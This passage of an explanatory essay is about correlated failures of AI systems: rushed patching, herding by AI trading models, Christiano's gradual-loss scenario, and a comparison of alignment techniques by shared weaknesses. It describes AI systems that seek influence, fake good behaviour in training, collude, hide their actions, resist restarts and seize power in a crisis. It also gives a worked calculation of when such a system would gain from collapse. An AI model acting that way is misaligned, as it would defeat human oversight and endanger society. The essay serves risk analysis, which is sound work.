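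AI may still have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and officials urged organisations to update their systems quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outage happened because some systems did not restart properly after the updates.

An urgent warning can make failures coincide even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of breaking something when they install a fix. About ten will do so, and each might break a different system in a different way. If the organisations spread the work over 100 days, there is one breakdown every ten days on average. If the warning makes them all rush to finish in two days, there are about five a day, and the contractors who normally help with repairs may be unable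 to keep up.

Waiting to install a security patch is also risky, because it gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw the patch fixes. According to the Los Angeles Times, Google has warned that attackers use AI to study patches and work out what those flaws are.

### Similar models in financial markets

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold similar investments and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock.

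Suppose 100 funds each own £10 million of the same bond, and each decides to sell its whole holding on 2% of days. The market can absorb £50 million of sales a day without a large fall in price. If the funds decide independently, sales stay within that limit on about 98% of days. If they all follow the same model, they all try to sell on the same 2% of days, for a total of £1 billion each time. The price then falls, which may trigger the model to sell more. The queue for robotaxi help has no such feedback while the number of requests stays fixed, because each answer shortens the queue.

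There is some evidence that language models are less prone to herding than people. Economists at the US Federal Reserve tested them in a classic experiment where traders can follow either their own information or the crowd, and found in 2025 that the models followed the crowd less often. But traders can act alike without copying one another. If they use the same model and read the same news, they may all decide separately to sell.

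Stock exchanges can at least halt trading with circuit breakers, but an emergency department has to keep treating patients during a failure.

### How society could become unable to recover

People in San Francisco and Wuhan could still get around by other means while the robotaxis were stuck. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how society might gradually lose such fallbacks.

In his account, companies and governments hand more and more work to automated systems that nobody fully understands. Now and then one fails visibly, as when an automated company might steal its investors' money. People fix the problem and carry on. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to slow down. Meanwhile they come to depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural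 disaster or a serious cyberattack puts some systems in conditions unlike those they trained on, and they fail. Those failures make conditions stranger for the other systems, which begin to fail as well.

Suppose a city has 100 failures a year, each of which stops 0.1% of its services for a day. Decades later it has one failure every ten years, but that failure stops 80% of services for a day, and few people remember how to do the work by hand. The average loss has fallen from 10% of a day's services per year to 8%. The long gaps between failures would look like progress, but during each gap the city would become less prepared for the next failure.

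This is a good reason not to treat a long run without disasters as proof of safety. It doesn't show that dependence will go that far, since institutions can keep alternatives and practise using them. Christiano is also vague about which systems would have to fail for a collapse, such as the electricity supply or control over armies. He tells the story to show what failure might look like, and he said when discussing it that he thought people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

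### Malfunction and the pursuit of influence

Automated systems could simply malfunction together, as the robotaxis in Wuhan apparently did. Christiano is more worried about systems that pursue influence. Training tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence might score very well, because good work would lead people to trust it with more responsibility. Developers could therefore create such a system by accident, and it might behave perfectly until a crisis offered it a quicker way to gain power.

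People would probably find it easier to recover from a malfunction than from a system that pursued influence, which might hide what it was doing or try to stop technicians from restarting it. But a malfunction can begin without any motive.

Critics object that the most influential systems would have good reason to prevent a collapse, because they would have the most to lose from one. Society might not survive if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely.

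The objection is weaker if the systems expect to lose their influence anyway. Suppose one system controls 10% of the economy, and a collapse would destroy 80% of the total. It would gain only by controlling more than half of what was left. But if it thinks there is a 90% chance that people will soon take all its influence away, cooperating leaves it with 1% of today's economy on average. It could match that by controlling 5% of what was left after a collapse.

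Such systems might not need an explicit agreement to act together. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many military commanders became warlords at around the same time as central authority broke down. The systems' chances of overturning society would depend heavily on how powerful each one is. Systems with about as much power as a company would struggle against opposition from people and other AI systems, but systems with the power of a state might find it much easier.

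None of this reasoning about motives applies to plain malfunction. A system that fails by accident does so however much it has to lose.

### Would the techniques that keep AI safe fail together?

Developers use alignment techniques to make AI systems behave as people intend. No single technique is fully reliable, so they combine several, as hospitals do with checks. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions.

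Dung and Mai compared seven techniques. Five of them are:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and change the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty.

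They judged whether each of several conditions could defeat each technique:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
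| Training on one narrow bad task spoils behaviour in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fit easily into how companies already train models, but the same five conditions could defeat all three. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition could defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in the most capable models. They also discuss Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own. It might avoid most of these conditions, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models,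 so companies would have little commercial reason to build it.

A weakness that safety techniques share can matter more than how many techniques there are. Suppose there is a 5% chance that models learn to fake good behaviour, which would defeat three techniques at once. Otherwise, each technique has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then about 5.1%. Adding a fourth technique with the same weakness lowers the chance of total failure only to about 5.0%. Suppose instead that one of the three is replaced with a technique that fails 10% of the time whether or not models fake good behaviour. The chance that all three fail then drops to about 0.6%.

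The table's entries are judgments rather than measurements. "Yes" means that a technique could fail under a condition, so two techniques marked "Yes" might still fail on different models. The overlap still matters for organisations that buy from several suppliers. If all the suppliers rely on the same few techniques, their models could share a dangerous tendency that no supplier detected in training.

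### What would turn a failure into a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis, distinguishes failures with a common cause from failures that spread. A shared defect might stop two services at once, or the loss of one service might disable the other. Failures with a common cause can look like a chain reaction, but preventing the first would not prevent the rest.

A local failure can spread into a catastrophe only if other services depend on whatever failed and the barriers that would normally contain the damage fail too. A backup supplier doesn't help if it needs the same power or communications that failed. The damage is also harder to contain if it slows repairs, or if people have the necessary equipment and skills but can no longer coordinate.

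San Francisco had a small version of these problems. The blackout stalled Waymo cars, and some got in the way of firefighters dealing with the cause of the blackout while city staff waited on hold. The damage stayed limited partly because the mayor quickly reached Waymo's executives and the company could suspend its service without paralysing the city. An electricity company that relied on a model to balance its network might be unable to turn the model off safely, even if it had full authority to do so.

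Even a global catastrophe might not be permanent. The analysis insists on a separate explanation of why recovery would be impossible, because a society that has not recovered by a certain date may still do so later. It divides the probability of a permanent loss into two parts:

P(catastrophe) × (1 − R) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

R is the chance that people avoid permanent loss after a catastrophe. The last term covers slower changes, such as people losing control over important decisions. The paper estimates none of these probabilities, but suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and R is 95%. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to permanent loss is then 0.05%. Raising R to 99% would cut this to 0.01%, the same reduction as preventing four out of five catastrophes.

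Prevention and recovery may not be independent, though. Rebuilding often depends on the same engineers, power supplies and communications that stop a failure from spreading. Losing them would make a catastrophe more likely and lower the chance of recovering from it.
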